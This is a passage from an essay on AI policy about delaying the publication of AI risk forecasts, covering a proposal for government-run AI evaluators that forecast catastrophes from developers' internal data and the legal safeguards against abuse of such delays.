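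The problem appears to have grown since. The government's AI testing centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could tone down the centre's findings to please AI companies. Others think closer contact with the president might bring it more money and influence. Either way, the centre would be a poor choice to decide alone which forecasts the public may read.

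### Forecasts made inside AI companies

A government could also produce sensitive forecasts itself, using information that independent forecasters never see. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI systems, called evaluators. They could read, but not alter, every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer carried on as planned.

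In one example, evaluators would assume that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger safeguards against biological misuse. They would estimate the chance that the model contributes substantially to an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029. If the probability passed a set threshold, the company would have to pause development and could resume once the forecast had stayed lower for a fixed period. Abaluck leaves the threshold for later work but says that a 10 percent risk of extinction within a year would demand immediate action.

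The evaluators may not be good enough yet. Abaluck finds that on ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, the best language models now do about as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. He would first test the evaluators on more frequent events, such as model release dates, and supplement them with human experts until the evaluators catch up.

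Those frequent events would also matter because the most consequential predictions would often be impossible to score. For example, if regulators block GPT-7 because of an alarming forecast, nobody learns whether the forecast was right.

To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would release only their probabilities and sealed explanations for regulators. Abaluck describes a dashboard of the probabilities but doesn't say who could see it. If it were public and gave each company's chance of automating its own research, it would rank the companies by how close they were, which could make a tight race more dangerous. If only regulators could see it, the public couldn't tell whether regulators had ignored a warning. The forecasts might not stay secret anyway, since people could infer from a sudden pause at one company that its forecast had crossed the threshold.

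A reasonable compromise would be to give regulators every figure immediately, show each company only its own figures, and publish them all after a fixed delay. The sealed explanations also need a release date, and only code and methods that would still be dangerous by then should stay sealed permanently. Any trading ban would have to cover staff with early access.

### Safeguards against misuse

De Mooy proposes standards for government review of AI models that would suit a delay on forecasts equally well. The US Supreme Court required similar protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. It held that a censor must either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and must bear the burden of proof there. Mark and Scher expect that a licensing system for AI models could satisfy such requirements. A secrecy rule for forecasts would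 still have to pass the much harder test for classified research.

The easiest safeguard is to require written reasons. Whoever orders a delay should state which readers might react dangerously, what somebody will do during the delay to reduce the harm, and when that work should finish. Citing "national security" or "might accelerate a race" would not be enough. The H5N1 board explained itself better than NIST did. It gave its reasons in public, so critics could challenge them and the researchers could answer them, and it reversed itself within months.

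A maximum period needs a defined starting point. De Mooy complains that the June order allows up to 30 days without establishing when the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens at the end. Officials could prolong the delay by repeatedly asking for more documents. For a forecast, the period should start when the author submits it. Temporary measures also tend to last longer than planned. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in their H5N1 experiments in January 2012, and *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* reports that it lasted more than eight months.

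Default release makes the maximum period binding. It works only if the author, or a keeper outside the government, holds a copy of the forecast and has the legal right to publish it when the period ends. NIST's red-teaming report had no default release date, and the agency has been able to stay silent about it for two years.

If a delay can last at most 36 days, an appeal panel would need to answer within about a week to be useful. Its members should not have taken part in the first decision, and they would have to read the forecast in confidence. An author's appeal doesn't help readers, who don't know that the forecast exists, so a separate official, such as an inspector general, could review withheld forecasts on their behalf.

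A decider with a bad motive would do the most damage by extending a delay, and the approach in *Freedman* is useful for handling extensions. The author shouldn't have to ask permission to publish on day 37. Whoever wants a longer delay should have to persuade the appeal panel with new evidence about the protective work, and if the panel agrees, it should set another fixed date.

Later publication is the only safeguard that lets the public judge whoever ordered a delay. De Mooy wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. Similar figures for forecasts would reveal too little. Suppose a board delays 12 of 40 forecasts in two years, and 11 of the 12 predict trouble for the companies that fund the board. The figures would show only that it had delayed 30 percent. Anyone could see the pattern once the forecasts and the board's written reasons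 for delaying them were public.
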